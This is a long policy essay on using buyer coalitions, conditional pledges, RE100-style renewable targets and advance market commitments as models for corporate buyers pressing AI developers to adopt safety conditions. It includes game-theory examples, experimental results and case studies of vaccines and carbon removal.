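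Organisers have had to pay the bonus about 33% of the time, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, although in theory a well-designed bonus costs them nothing because the project always succeeds. This risk can make the offer more persuasive. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* that offering a bonus is evidence of a project's quality, because organisers with strong projects are less likely to have to pay and so are more willing to offer one.

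In the experiment most like the twenty-buyer game, owners decided whether to sell assets that were worth more together. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), Tabarrok's post on his paper with Cason and Zubrickas, summarises the results. Each owner could only accept or refuse, and owners who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often groups reached the threshold. The near-doubling is similar to the improvement calculated above, from 31% to 54%.

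Refunds matter less when contributions do some good even below the threshold. In the experiment in *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), contributions always brought some return, and groups that reached the threshold got an additional return. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. A coalition might therefore manage without a bonus if its members benefit from each new signature, for instance because each new signatory shares its security reviews.

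None of these experiments involved companies. A student who misjudges the others loses a few dollars in a session of about an hour, whereas a company's managers have months to consult lawyers, find out what competitors are doing and change their minds.

### Letting each buyer set its own condition

An organiser who has to pick one threshold may pick badly. Suppose five of the twenty buyers would sign if at least five took part, ten more insist on at least twelve, and the last five will never sign. A pledge with a threshold of five would attract five buyers. But if the organiser asks each buyer for its own minimum and looks for the largest group that meets every member's minimum, fifteen can sign together.

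Economists call such schemes conditional contribution mechanisms. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018), Reischmann and Oechssler studied one in which people could revise their conditions over repeated rounds. In their experiments, people using this mechanism contributed more than people who simply chose whether to give.

Many people do seem to give more when others do. Cason and colleagues cite a review of eighteen public-goods experiments that classed 62% of participants as conditional cooperators of this kind. The remaining difficulty is that a buyer who hopes to free-ride can set an impossibly high minimum for its pledge and blame the others when it isn't met.

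### Why large gains can mean small coalitions

No court can force countries to stay in an international agreement, so these agreements have to be self-enforcing. The economist Scott Barrett has studied how large they can become. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that they can do little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why with a simple model.

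The threshold in the model depends on the costs and benefits of acting. Acting costs a member *c* and is worth *d* to every country, including those outside the agreement. The members decide together whether to act. If all *k* of them do, each gains *dk* − *c*, so they act only when *k* is greater than *c*/*d*.

The smallest group of countries that find it worthwhile to act together is stable. If one left, the others would stop acting, and the country that left would lose the whole benefit. If a country left a larger group, the others would carry on, so it could save the cost and keep most of the benefit. Larger groups therefore shrink to the smallest size at which acting is still worthwhile.

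The next table applies the model to twenty buyers who each pay 2 for joining.

| Value to each buyer of one member's action | Stable number of members | Total net gain if all 20 joined | Total net gain from the stable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 19 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 80 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 560 | 56 |

When each action is worth little, acting is worthwhile only if almost everyone joins, and even then there is little to gain. When each action is worth 1.5, two members are enough to make acting worthwhile, and the other eighteen can rely on those two to continue. The stable group of two then achieves only a tenth of what all twenty could achieve together.

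Barrett found the same pattern when countries interact repeatedly and can punish each other for leaving. In examples published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, up to 102 countries could sustain full cooperation in one case, but only 67 in another where the gains were more than twice as large.

An AI developer's decision on an indivisible safety condition is closer to the twenty-buyer game, because seven members achieve nothing if the developer needs to see ten. The coalition can grow to ten, but Barrett's reasoning suggests that it will not grow much beyond that, so it would have no members to spare. The same reasoning casts doubt on Tabarrok's idea of requiring everyone to sign. If nineteen of the twenty buyers have signed, each would gain 3 by going ahead and at most a small bonus by giving up, so they would benefit from lowering the threshold to nineteen. The organiser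 has no reason to object, since it would otherwise owe nineteen bonuses. A buyer who expects the threshold to be lowered will therefore stay out.

Companies have one advantage over countries because, as Barrett points out, they can write a lawful agreement into a contract and have a court enforce it. A court can hold a member to the contract, but it will not stop the members from amending it if they all agree. They could give a trustee their deposits with instructions to return the money unless all twenty sign. But if one refused, the other nineteen could still start a new pledge the next day.

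Barrett also notes that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum they require to come into force. This suggests that the minimum mainly helps countries act at the same time, and something else persuades the others to join. The Montreal Protocol, for example, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it. The closest equivalent for a group of buyers would be useful services that only members can get.

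### Conditional pledges in practice

At least one group of corporate buyers has tried a pledge of this kind. In March 2012, PVH, the American company that owns Calvin Klein, signed an agreement with labour groups on fire safety in Bangladeshi garment factories. The agreement would take effect only when four companies had signed. The German retailer Tchibo joined that September, but no others followed. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Dozens of companies signed a broader agreement within weeks.

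The condition protected PVH from having to pay for a scheme with only one or two members, but it did not persuade other companies to sign. This is the stable failure in the twenty-buyer game. The disaster seems to have ended it by making staying out much worse for each company and by convincing each that the others would join.

The best-known conditional promises in AI have come from developers and campaigners, not from buyers. Anthropic, for example, is willing to slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, but it has not specified how many companies would be enough. The campaign around the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came closer to an assurance contract by inviting people to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 made the same promise. People who sign up for a march risk very little, so that pledge is weak evidence of whether companies would commit their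 budgets.

### Adapting the contract to companies

In the twenty-buyer game, the buyers know that ten signatures are enough, but real buyers would have to guess how much business a developer is willing to lose. If they set the threshold too low, the pledge takes effect, the developer still refuses, and the members' sacrifice achieves nothing. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups that knew how much they had to contribute to avoid a collective loss usually contributed enough, while groups that knew only a range almost always contributed too little.

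Buyers who offer a reward, such as a longer contract or a higher price, can avoid guessing how high to set the threshold by making the pledge bind only once the developer has accepted their condition in writing. This does not work for a threat to leave, because members bear the cost of leaving precisely when the developer refuses. Buyers making a threat could instead set the threshold well above their best estimate, or begin with a condition the developer can easily meet and ask for more as the coalition grows.

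The threshold should be a sum of money rather than a number of signatures, because some buyers spend a thousand times as much as others. For the $500 million condition in the earlier example, it might be $1 billion in combined yearly spending with the developer. Few companies will want competitors to see what they spend, so an accounting firm could collect the figures and announce only the total.

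A threshold weighted by size can give one large member too much power. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries to ratify it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A buyer coalition can limit this power by recruiting members whose combined spending exceeds the threshold. If prospective members spend $1.5 billion and the threshold is $1 billion, no single company that spends less than $500 million can block the pledge. However, each of those companies has more reason to think the others will reach the threshold without it.

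A public statement of intent is hard to enforce. In the game, a member that signs and then does nothing saves 2. The organiser could therefore ask each signer to place a deposit larger than 2 in escrow, an account held by a neutral third party. If cheating has only a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit has to be larger than 4. Members get their money back if the pledge fails or once they have done what they promised. The coalition could instead use binding arbitration, which the companies that signed the broader Bangladesh agreement accepted. Two global unions later brought cases against two of those companies, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. Either arrangement would also make the coalition's threat more credible to the developer, so the coalition could be smaller.

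Contracts that end at different times weaken even a sincere pledge. Suppose all the members have three-year contracts with evenly spread renewal dates. A coalition that supplies 6% of a developer's revenue can then withdraw only about 2% in the first year, plus whatever its members spend above their contractual minimums. The pledge could name a start date two or three years ahead, and members could arrange for their next contracts to end just before it. The pledge would then need a way to update its safety condition, because models may change so much by that date that the original condition no longer fits.

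Publishing the list of members makes it easier to notice anyone who breaks the promise, and it may encourage conditional cooperators to join. But it can also help the developer break up the coalition. If ten companies are needed and exactly ten have signed, the developer has to win over only one of them, and a generous discount would cost it far less than complying. Cason and colleagues showed participants both the running total and each contribution. A coalition could instead publish only the total until it reaches the threshold, and release the names afterward, when the deposits already bind the signers.

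A member might also keep its promise only on paper, by ending its contract with the developer and buying the same model through a reseller. This would be easy with Claude, which Amazon and Google resell. The pledge should cover the developer's models wherever a member or its subsidiaries buy them. Each year, a senior finance officer could certify the company's spending, and an auditor could check a sample of its cloud bills. Models built into other companies' software are harder to trace, because a customer may not know which model a coding assistant or customer-service tool uses. Members could exempt small amounts of such use and ask their largest software suppliers to disclose which models they rely on.

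## RE100 and the difference between a claim and a change

RE100's members can also meet their target of 100% renewable electricity only on paper, by buying certificates from wind farms that were already running when they joined. RE100 publishes data on its members, and researchers have studied the certificates closely, so there is good evidence on whether these buyers change what their suppliers produce.

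### How RE100 works

A company joins RE100 by announcing the year in which it will reach 100% renewable electricity. It then reports its electricity use and renewable purchases by country each year through CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies. RE100 checks these reports against its Technical Criteria, the rules on which purchases count. Under RE100's reporting guidance for 2026, a member's progress is its qualifying renewable electricity divided by its total electricity use.

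Members must buy renewable electricity in the same market where they use it, so certificates from a German wind farm do not count towards a factory in Japan. The plants must also have opened or had a major refit within the past 15 years, although members may cover up to 15% of their electricity use from older ones. Suppose a member uses 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year and buys 500 from recent wind farms and 400 from an old dam. RE100 would count all 500 from the wind farms but only 150 from the dam, and record progress of 65%. The age limit has exceptions, including contracts that took effect before 2024 and projects whose output the member was the first to buy.

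RE100 publishes the results in a yearly progress table, described in *How RE100 members are held to account* (RE100, 2026). The table gives each member's target year, its recognised progress, and how much of its claim lacked data or was not credible. Members can move their deadlines quite easily, by notifying Climate Group and confirming the new year in writing. In one reporting round, eight members brought their target forward and seven made theirs less ambitious.

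RE100's 400 or more members operate in 140 markets and use more than 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, according to RE100's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026). The 2024 disclosure report (RE100, 2025), published in May 2025 and mostly covering calendar year 2023, shows that members' use of renewable electricity had grown quickly in several difficult markets.

| Market | Renewable share in the previous report | Renewable share in the 2024 report |
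|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25% | 36% |
| China | 50% | 59% |
| India | 23% | 39% |
| Vietnam | 30% | 58% |

Across all markets, members said that 53% of their electricity was renewable, but RE100 recognised only 42%. The gap is mostly because some members reported what they bought in each country but not what they used there, so RE100 could not calculate a percentage. Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Starbucks and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev used most of the electricity involved.

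### What a certificate is

In a market with certificates, a wind farm can sell both its electricity, which mixes with everyone else's on the grid, and a certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates. The certificate's buyer can report zero emissions for one MWh of its own electricity use. Certificates that a company buys separately from its electricity are called unbundled.

Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its share of the grid's emissions is 40,000 tonnes. It then buys 100,000 certificates from an existing wind farm and reports zero emissions from its electricity. The company still runs on the same mix of electricity, and the wind farm generates what it would have generated anyway. On paper, the 40,000 tonnes now belong to customers who did not buy certificates.

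The purchase in this example lacks additionality, which means that it caused nothing that would not have happened anyway. Certificates could in principle be additional, because developers would build more wind farms if the certificate price stayed high enough for long enough. But existing plants can supply certificates at almost no extra cost, which keeps the price low.

### How much of the reported progress comes from certificates

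In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), Anders Bjørn and three colleagues estimated how much the certificates affected companies' reported emissions. They studied 115 companies with climate goals approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. These companies reported that emissions from the energy they bought fell 31% between 2015 and 2019. Without the certificates, the fall was roughly 10%, Newswise reported, so certificates accounted for about two-thirds of the reported reduction.

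That calculation counts no emission reductions from the certificates. If some of them did help get plants built, emissions actually fell by more than 10%. Bjørn's team also did not select the companies based on RE100 membership, and the data end before RE100 introduced its age limit.

In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) later tested how stricter rules would affect 206 companies, which had more than doubled their certificate purchases between their base year, typically 2019, and 2022. The researchers excluded certificates that came from too far away, from plants that were too old, or from outside a power purchase agreement. The companies' combined emissions reduction shrank only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. Much of this contrast may arise because the combined reduction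 depends mostly on the largest emitters, while the share counts every company equally.

The correction is smaller than in the earlier study partly because many certificates pass the stricter tests. Passing them does not prove additionality, since a new plant near the buyer might have been built without the buyer's contract. A few companies had replaced weak certificates with ones that would pass, and stricter rules would improve their results. The existing rules give them no more credit than companies that buy the cheapest certificates.

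### Contracts that help to build plants

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a plant's output. Most of the cost of a wind or solar farm comes before it sells any electricity, so its developer usually has to borrow, and lenders want to know what the plant will earn. They can estimate this from a PPA with a financially sound company.

In a virtual PPA, the company guarantees the plant a price and settles the difference from the market price in cash, without having to take the electricity. If the guaranteed price is $40 per MWh and the market price falls to $30, the company pays the plant $10. If the market price rises to $55, the plant pays the company $15. The plant earns $40 per MWh in both cases, and the company normally receives the certificates. Walmart had the largest volume of PPAs that RE100 could both recognise and publish, at 3.5 TWh in a year, and four-fifths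 of it was virtual.

Even a PPA for a new plant may not be fully additional, because another buyer might have signed instead. Suppose a wind farm will generate 300,000 MWh a year, and there was a 30% chance that it would not have gone ahead without this contract. The company can claim all 300,000 MWh, but the expected increase in renewable electricity is 90,000 MWh a year.

RE100's members rely more on unbundled certificates than on PPAs. In the 2024 disclosure report, these certificates made up 39% of their renewable electricity and PPAs 27%. Most of the rest came from ordinary contracts with electricity suppliers. The report also followed 305 companies over two years, during which their electricity use grew by about 12%. The next table shows their electricity use, with the total at the start set to 100 and the other figures calculated from RE100's percentages.

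| | Start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity use | 100 | 112 |
| Renewable, by the companies' own count | 48 | 65 |
| Remainder, by the companies' own count | 52 | 47 |
| Renewable, as recognised by RE100 | 41 | 49 |
| Remainder, by RE100's count | 59 | 63 |

The companies reported cutting their use of non-renewable electricity by about 10%, but RE100 calculated that the electricity they could not show to be renewable rose by about 6%. Incomplete reporting explains some of the difference, and mergers and sales of businesses affect both sets of figures. But certificates and supply contracts accounted for most of the growth in renewable purchases, while PPAs delivered little more than two years before.

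RE100 introduced the age limit to move members towards newer plants. Members bought 63% of their renewable electricity from plants less than 15 years old, up from 53% a year earlier, and RE100 thinks the coming limit was probably the reason. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, because members reported the plant's age for 73% of their purchases, up from 52%. The average reported age increased from 11 to 13 years. Either way, a member that switches from an old dam to an eight-year-old wind farm has not caused anyone to build either plant.

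### The fight over the accounting rules

RE100 cannot define renewable claims entirely by itself, because its members also report emissions under the non-profit Greenhouse Gas Protocol. According to *A proposed clean-energy rule could shake up corporate America—and your portfolio* (Feibus, 2026), 97% of S&P 500 companies with net-zero targets follow the Protocol's practices. Under its rules, companies have to report emissions from purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure gives credit for certificates and PPAs.

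In October 2025 the Protocol proposed two stricter tests for the market-based figure. Large organisations would have to match their electricity use with renewable generation in the same hour instead of the same year. The generation would also have to be deliverable, meaning it could plausibly reach the place where the company uses electricity.

Hourly matching can greatly reduce the share of a company's electricity that counts as renewable. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 10 megawatts, or 240 MWh a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces 30 megawatts for eight hours a day. The farm also generates 240 MWh a day, so the data centre counts as 100% renewable under yearly matching. Under hourly matching, solar power covers only the 80 MWh that the data centre uses during those eight hours, and the figure falls to 33%. To raise it, the owner would have to pay for batteries,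 night-time wind or some other source.

Argus Media reported that of the 909 respondents to the consultation's question on hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support and 22% were in favour. Among companies, support was only 12%. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) shows that companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of all responses, so the overall result mainly reflects the views of organisations that would have to follow the rule or help others follow it. Non-profits and academics were split.

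Bjørn, his co-author Matthew Brander and four others complained to the Protocol that its proposal left out additionality. They argued that the research in favour of hourly matching nearly always assumes that companies buy from new plants. They cited a 2023 study by Wilson Ricks and colleagues on hydrogen production, in which hourly matching lost its effect on emissions once the researchers dropped that assumption. They also cited research on France, where certificates must already meet a deliverability requirement and almost all the benefit goes to large old hydroelectric plants. Bassen, the chair of the Protocol's standards board, replied on 24 August that the board and its working group would consider these points (Bassen 2026).

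Three of the complaint's signatories work for WattTime, a non-profit whose director, Gavin McCormick, favours a third option that he calls cheaper and more effective. But the complaint's central argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A company could match every hour of its consumption with power from an existing dam nearby without changing the grid. The signatories say Google and Amazon have already begun to sign contracts for electricity from old plants.

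The buyers' main objection was that strict rules would drive companies away. In April 2026 more than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon and General Motors, asked for some of the changes to be optional (Insurance Journal, 2026). ESG Today's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol that Tougher Scope 2 Reporting* described a letter arguing that the rules would slow companies' move to clean energy. A study commissioned by Meta found that the rules would push the company's investment towards California, which already has more solar power than it can use each spring, and away from the Midwest, where coal still generates 30% of the electricity. Meta has an interest in that finding, but a deliverability rule does reward companies for buying near their own buildings, even if the need is greater elsewhere.

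Whether lower participation matters depends on how much the lost purchases were achieving. Suppose one in ten purchases leads to new generation under the loose rules and one in two under the strict rules. The strict rules do more good if more than a fifth of the purchases continue. These numbers are invented, and the complaint gives a reason to doubt the second one. If hourly matching without additionality makes purchases no more effective, driving buyers away only reduces the amount of new generation. The buyers and the complainants want different things, but their arguments together count heavily against the proposal as written.

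In July 2026 the Protocol's board asked its working group to develop several reporting approaches, so hourly matching could still end up optional. Uncertainty about the rules may be discouraging buyers. John Powers, a former Schneider Electric executive, said in Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that fewer companies had signed PPAs in 2026, partly because they were waiting for the rules and partly because demand from data centres had raised prices.

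SBTi has made hourly matching voluntary in its new standard. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that SBTi will still require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. This disclosure would let outsiders tell the solar-powered data centre in the example from one that runs on clean electricity all night.

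### Lobbying governments

In some countries, RE100's members cannot buy much renewable electricity even if they are willing to pay for it. The problem is worst in South Korea, where 70 members, or 38% of those operating there, reported obstacles to buying it, and only 4% had reached 100% renewable electricity. RE100 therefore also lobbies governments to change the rules of their electricity markets.

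In May 2025 the head of RE100, Ollie Wilson, said on Korean television that renewables should supply at least 33% of electricity by 2030. A month later the new president, Lee Jae-myung, named RE100 in an inaugural speech as a way to make Korean companies more competitive. By the end of the year the government had made 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030 a priority. It also removed the minimum size for power purchase agreements with on-site plants, as RE100 had recommended.

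RE100 presents the new target as a result of its members' demand and its own policy work. It does so in a report meant partly to attract members, and the change of government is an obvious alternative explanation. Lee had already raised RE100 in a televised presidential debate in 2022, so the lobbying in 2025 can hardly have introduced the idea. The members may have had more influence through their purchasing than through lobbying. Korea depends on exports, so its government has reason to worry if foreign customers want goods made with renewable electricity that Korean factories cannot get. The 100 gigawatts are still a target, and the head of a Korean partner organisation says high costs and a limited grid continue to hold buyers back.

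The evidence is better for China, because RE100 named specific faults before the government corrected them. China began issuing green electricity certificates in 2017. A project could sell both a certificate and a carbon offset for the same electricity, so two buyers could claim the same benefit. The certificates also never expired. RE100 set out its concerns in a 2020 assessment and discussed them with the government-linked institute that works on the scheme. In 2024 the authorities stopped projects from using both schemes at once and made certificates valid for only two years. RE100 and the institute jointly announced in May 2025 that the certificates now met RE100's criteria.

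RE100 again claims much of the credit, and the sequence of events makes that plausible, though China may have had its own reasons to reform its carbon market. The reform made claims more reliable, but it did not itself add any wind or solar power. China was already building far more than RE100's members needed. It added 134 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the first half of 2024. Even if those plants average only 15% of their maximum output, they will generate about 176 TWh a year, more than twice what the members use in China.

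### What a target for safer AI should count

A coalition of AI buyers could easily copy RE100's weaker side. Suppose its members promised to buy only from developers with a safety certificate by 2030, and the certificate required outside evaluation of new models. Anthropic apparently plans to accept outside evaluators anyway, so members could reach 100% by buying Claude without any developer changing how it develops AI. The target might put pressure on OpenAI and Google, but only if enough business moved away from them, and nobody could tell from the members' percentages whether it had.

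The coalition could avoid this by measuring developers instead of members. Before announcing a condition, it could record what each developer already does and has publicly promised to do, then count only improvements on that record. This test is rough, like RE100's age limit, because a developer might have made the improvement anyway. But it would at least stop members from taking credit for practices that existed before the coalition did. Members' purchases would then matter as a way to bring about improvements, just as a PPA matters because it helps finance a plant.

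A coalition too small to change a developer's behavior might achieve more by asking for a law. RE100's members use about 2% of the world's electricity, but a change in Korean or Chinese rules affects buyers who never joined. A safety law would likewise bind every developer that sells in the country, and buyers outside the coalition would share the cost through higher prices. Governments that want companies to adopt AI might listen to banks and hospitals that say they cannot rely on it without better evidence of safety.

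But buyers can also use the same influence to weaken rules. Apple and Mars are among RE100's largest users of PPAs, and both signed the letter against stricter Scope 2 reporting. Companies that depend on cheap, up-to-date AI models may object just as strongly to a safety law that could raise prices or delay releases. A coalition could therefore require members to promise, when they join, not to lobby against a law that imposes the condition they accepted.

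## Advance market commitments, from vaccines to carbon removal

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, made before a product exists or is available at scale, to buy it if it meets a set specification. This avoids the main weakness of RE100's certificates, which buyers can get from wind farms that are already running. Donors piloted the idea with a childhood vaccine, and Frontier's members have since adapted it to carbon removal.

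### Why suppliers underinvest

Suppose a manufacturer can build a vaccine factory for $100 million. The factory will make 50 million doses over its lifetime, so building it costs $2 a dose, and each dose costs another $1 to produce. The governments that would buy the vaccine value it at $4 a dose, which is $1 more than the full cost, so the factory is worth building.

However, the two sides bargain over the price only when the factory is finished. By then the manufacturer has spent the $100 million, and any price above $1 is better for it than no sale. If they split the remaining $3 of value equally, the price is $2.50. The manufacturer recovers only $1.50 of the $2 a dose that it spent on the factory and loses $25 million. A manufacturer that foresees this will not build. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a promise made before construction can solve it. If the governments bind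 themselves to pay $3.50, each side gains 50 cents a dose.

A buyer coalition can make the problem worse. A manufacturer that gets a poor offer from one government can try another, but not if they all bargain together. Buyers who want a supplier to invest in something new therefore have to give up some of the bargaining power they gained by combining.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives two other reasons why companies neglect vaccines for poor countries, which are that those countries cannot pay much and that politicians press for lower prices once a vaccine exists. In 2004 Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) for diseases such as malaria. Donors would top up the price of any new vaccine that met technical benchmarks, provided the manufacturer kept its own price close to the cost of production. Because donors pay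 only if a vaccine is developed, they don't have to guess which laboratory will succeed, as they do when they give research grants.

### The pneumococcal pilot

The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment (AMC) for a vaccine. They chose a product that was nearly ready. Companies already sold a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines against the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The donors' main task was to get manufacturers to build enough production capacity.

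The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that committed to supply a given fraction of them secured the same fraction of the fund, paid as a bonus on its first sales. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Averaged over each company's 300 million doses in ten years, the bonus is 75 cents a dose.

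A plain subsidy per dose would have given a manufacturer much less reason to build a large factory. If the donors had offered an extra $3.50 per dose, the $1.5 billion would have run out after about 430 million doses. A sole supplier making 30 million doses a year would have collected it all in about 14 years, and one making 200 million in just over two. The larger factory would have brought the money in sooner but cost far more to build. Under the pilot's rule, the smaller factory earns $225 million and the larger one $1.5 billion, so each extra million doses of yearly capacity brings the manufacturer another $7.5 million.

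### What the pilot achieved

By 2016, countries in the scheme were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the pilot, compared it with Gavi's purchases of rotavirus vaccine, which had no AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

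The comparison is suggestive, but two vaccines can spread at different speeds for many reasons. Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual", because nobody knows when the vaccine would have arrived without the fund, or at what price. They argue that the fund was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for only $83. That is a good argument for spending money on the vaccine but a weaker one for the AMC, since the donors could have spent the same $1.5 billion on ordinary purchases.

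Gavi's second evaluation drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared uptake with that of three other vaccines. The evaluators concluded that the pilot had increased supply by making manufacturers more confident of demand, and that it had sped up uptake, though demand might have been high anyway. They found no evidence that it had accelerated research on new vaccines, but manufacturers did develop multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose.

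The pilot had other weaknesses. Countries faced serious shortages in the first three or four years, and Gavi's demand forecasts were so optimistic that manufacturers came to trust them less. Price competition was weak, partly because a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, did not qualify until 2019.

Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one manufacturer would probably have taken less, but they defend the price. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the manufacturers would refuse the lower price. The 4% figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings, but the reasoning applies to any product that is worth far more than it costs.

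### How Frontier buys carbon removal

Stripe, Google and other companies launched Frontier in 2022. Its staff have assessed more than 500 carbon removal companies, a job few buyers could do alone. Frontier's *Apply* describes two kinds of purchase.

| | Prepurchase | Offtake agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $250,000 to $1.5 million | $10 million to $50 million |
| When members pay | Before delivery | If and when the supplier delivers |
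| Evidence the supplier needs | Laboratory results | A small pilot in real conditions |
| Expected delivery | First tonnes within about two years | 10,000 tonnes or more within five years |

If a supplier fails, members lose the money they spent on a prepurchase but owe nothing under an offtake agreement. The supplier can show an offtake agreement to lenders, much as a wind farm developer does with a power purchase agreement.

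Frontier looks for methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years and could one day remove over half a billion tonnes a year for less than $100 a tonne. Buyers can check at delivery how much carbon a supplier has removed, though Frontier counts fewer tonnes when a method is hard to measure. Frontier's staff have to judge a method's future price and scale before signing, because buyers can't check either at delivery. Frontier picks its suppliers, so its results depend on how well its staff choose, whereas the vaccine pilot was open to any manufacturer that met its specification.

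In June 2026 Frontier added $915 million, bringing its total to $1.8 billion. Besides Google and Anthropic, the buyers include Stripe, Shopify, Salesforce and H&M Group. CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026) noted that Frontier has not disclosed how much each contributes. The new money will go mainly to 10 to 15 projects, with contracts of eight to ten years. Frontier will favour projects with a credible prospect of government support by the time their contracts end, because it thinks removal on the scale needed will cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That support is uncertain. Lashof, Riedl and Schumer (2026), in *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*, report that the United States has delayed a federal purchasing programme and cancelled funding for several large projects.

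Frontier's *Progress* page showed in October 2026 that members had contracted for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal for $679 million, or about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the total, more than two-thirds of it since November 2025. Frontier warns that some of the rest may never be delivered. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) blamed delays on slow verification, equipment that performed poorly at larger scale and long waits for underground storage.

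New plants take years to build, so a low delivery rate so far is not a sign of failure. But it is too early to know whether most of these contracts will deliver what the members agreed to buy. Frontier points out that the number of carbon removal companies has grown from about a dozen to hundreds since 2022. Frontier was the first offtake buyer for five of the seven companies it signed offtake contracts with in 2025, so it probably helped them. Its effect on the whole industry is much harder to isolate, because Microsoft was buying about 20 times as much.

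### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft made about 90% of durable carbon removal purchases in 2025, according to figures from the tracking service CDR.fyi in ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases* (2026). Durable removal stores carbon for centuries or longer. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) called the market's reliance on so few buyers a critical vulnerability.

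On 11 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees were telling project developers that purchases were on hold, in one case citing financial reasons. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that at least three developers heard Microsoft was shelving contracts under negotiation.

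Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, replied that the programme had not ended. She said in S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026) that the company might sometimes "adjust the pace or volume" of its purchases but had not lowered its ambition.

Microsoft continued to buy carbon removal. In May it agreed to buy 650,000 tonnes from BioCirc, according to Enki AI's *DAC Market Dynamics, Microsoft’s 52 Mt Portfolio, Bio Circ Deal*. In June it signed a contract for nearly 37,000 tonnes with the Indian company Alt Carbon, according to Servan (2026), *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*. At its 2025 pace, Microsoft would have contracted for this combined amount in about nine days.

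Microsoft also said its earlier purchases might already be enough to meet its climate targets, CNA reported. A company that buys to meet its own target has reason to stop when it gets there, even if its suppliers still need customers. Microsoft's signed contracts should still bring suppliers billions of dollars over the coming years. The suppliers most at risk are those that planned around contracts Microsoft had not yet signed. They face the hold-up problem again because they invested without a binding promise from any buyer.

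Other buyers cannot quickly fill the gap. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) reports that purchases by companies outside Microsoft and Frontier grew by 151% a year between 2021 and 2025. Even at that exceptional rate, they would need about two and a half years to replace a buyer with 90% of the market. But these smaller customers matter more to suppliers' current business. They had signed for only 17% of all contracted tonnes but accounted for 90% of the tonnes delivered, because Microsoft and Frontier mostly buy from projects not yet running.

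A pooled fund can protect suppliers from this kind of shock only if no member dominates it. Frontier keeps its members' shares private, so suppliers cannot tell whether it meets that condition. A coalition of AI buyers could limit each member to, say, a fifth of the fund and make every contribution legally binding before announcing the total.

### What an AI fund could buy

An AMC for AI safety would need a specification that buyers can test at delivery. A promise to pay for "safe AI" would be useless, because the buyers and the supplier could argue indefinitely about whether the supplier had provided it.

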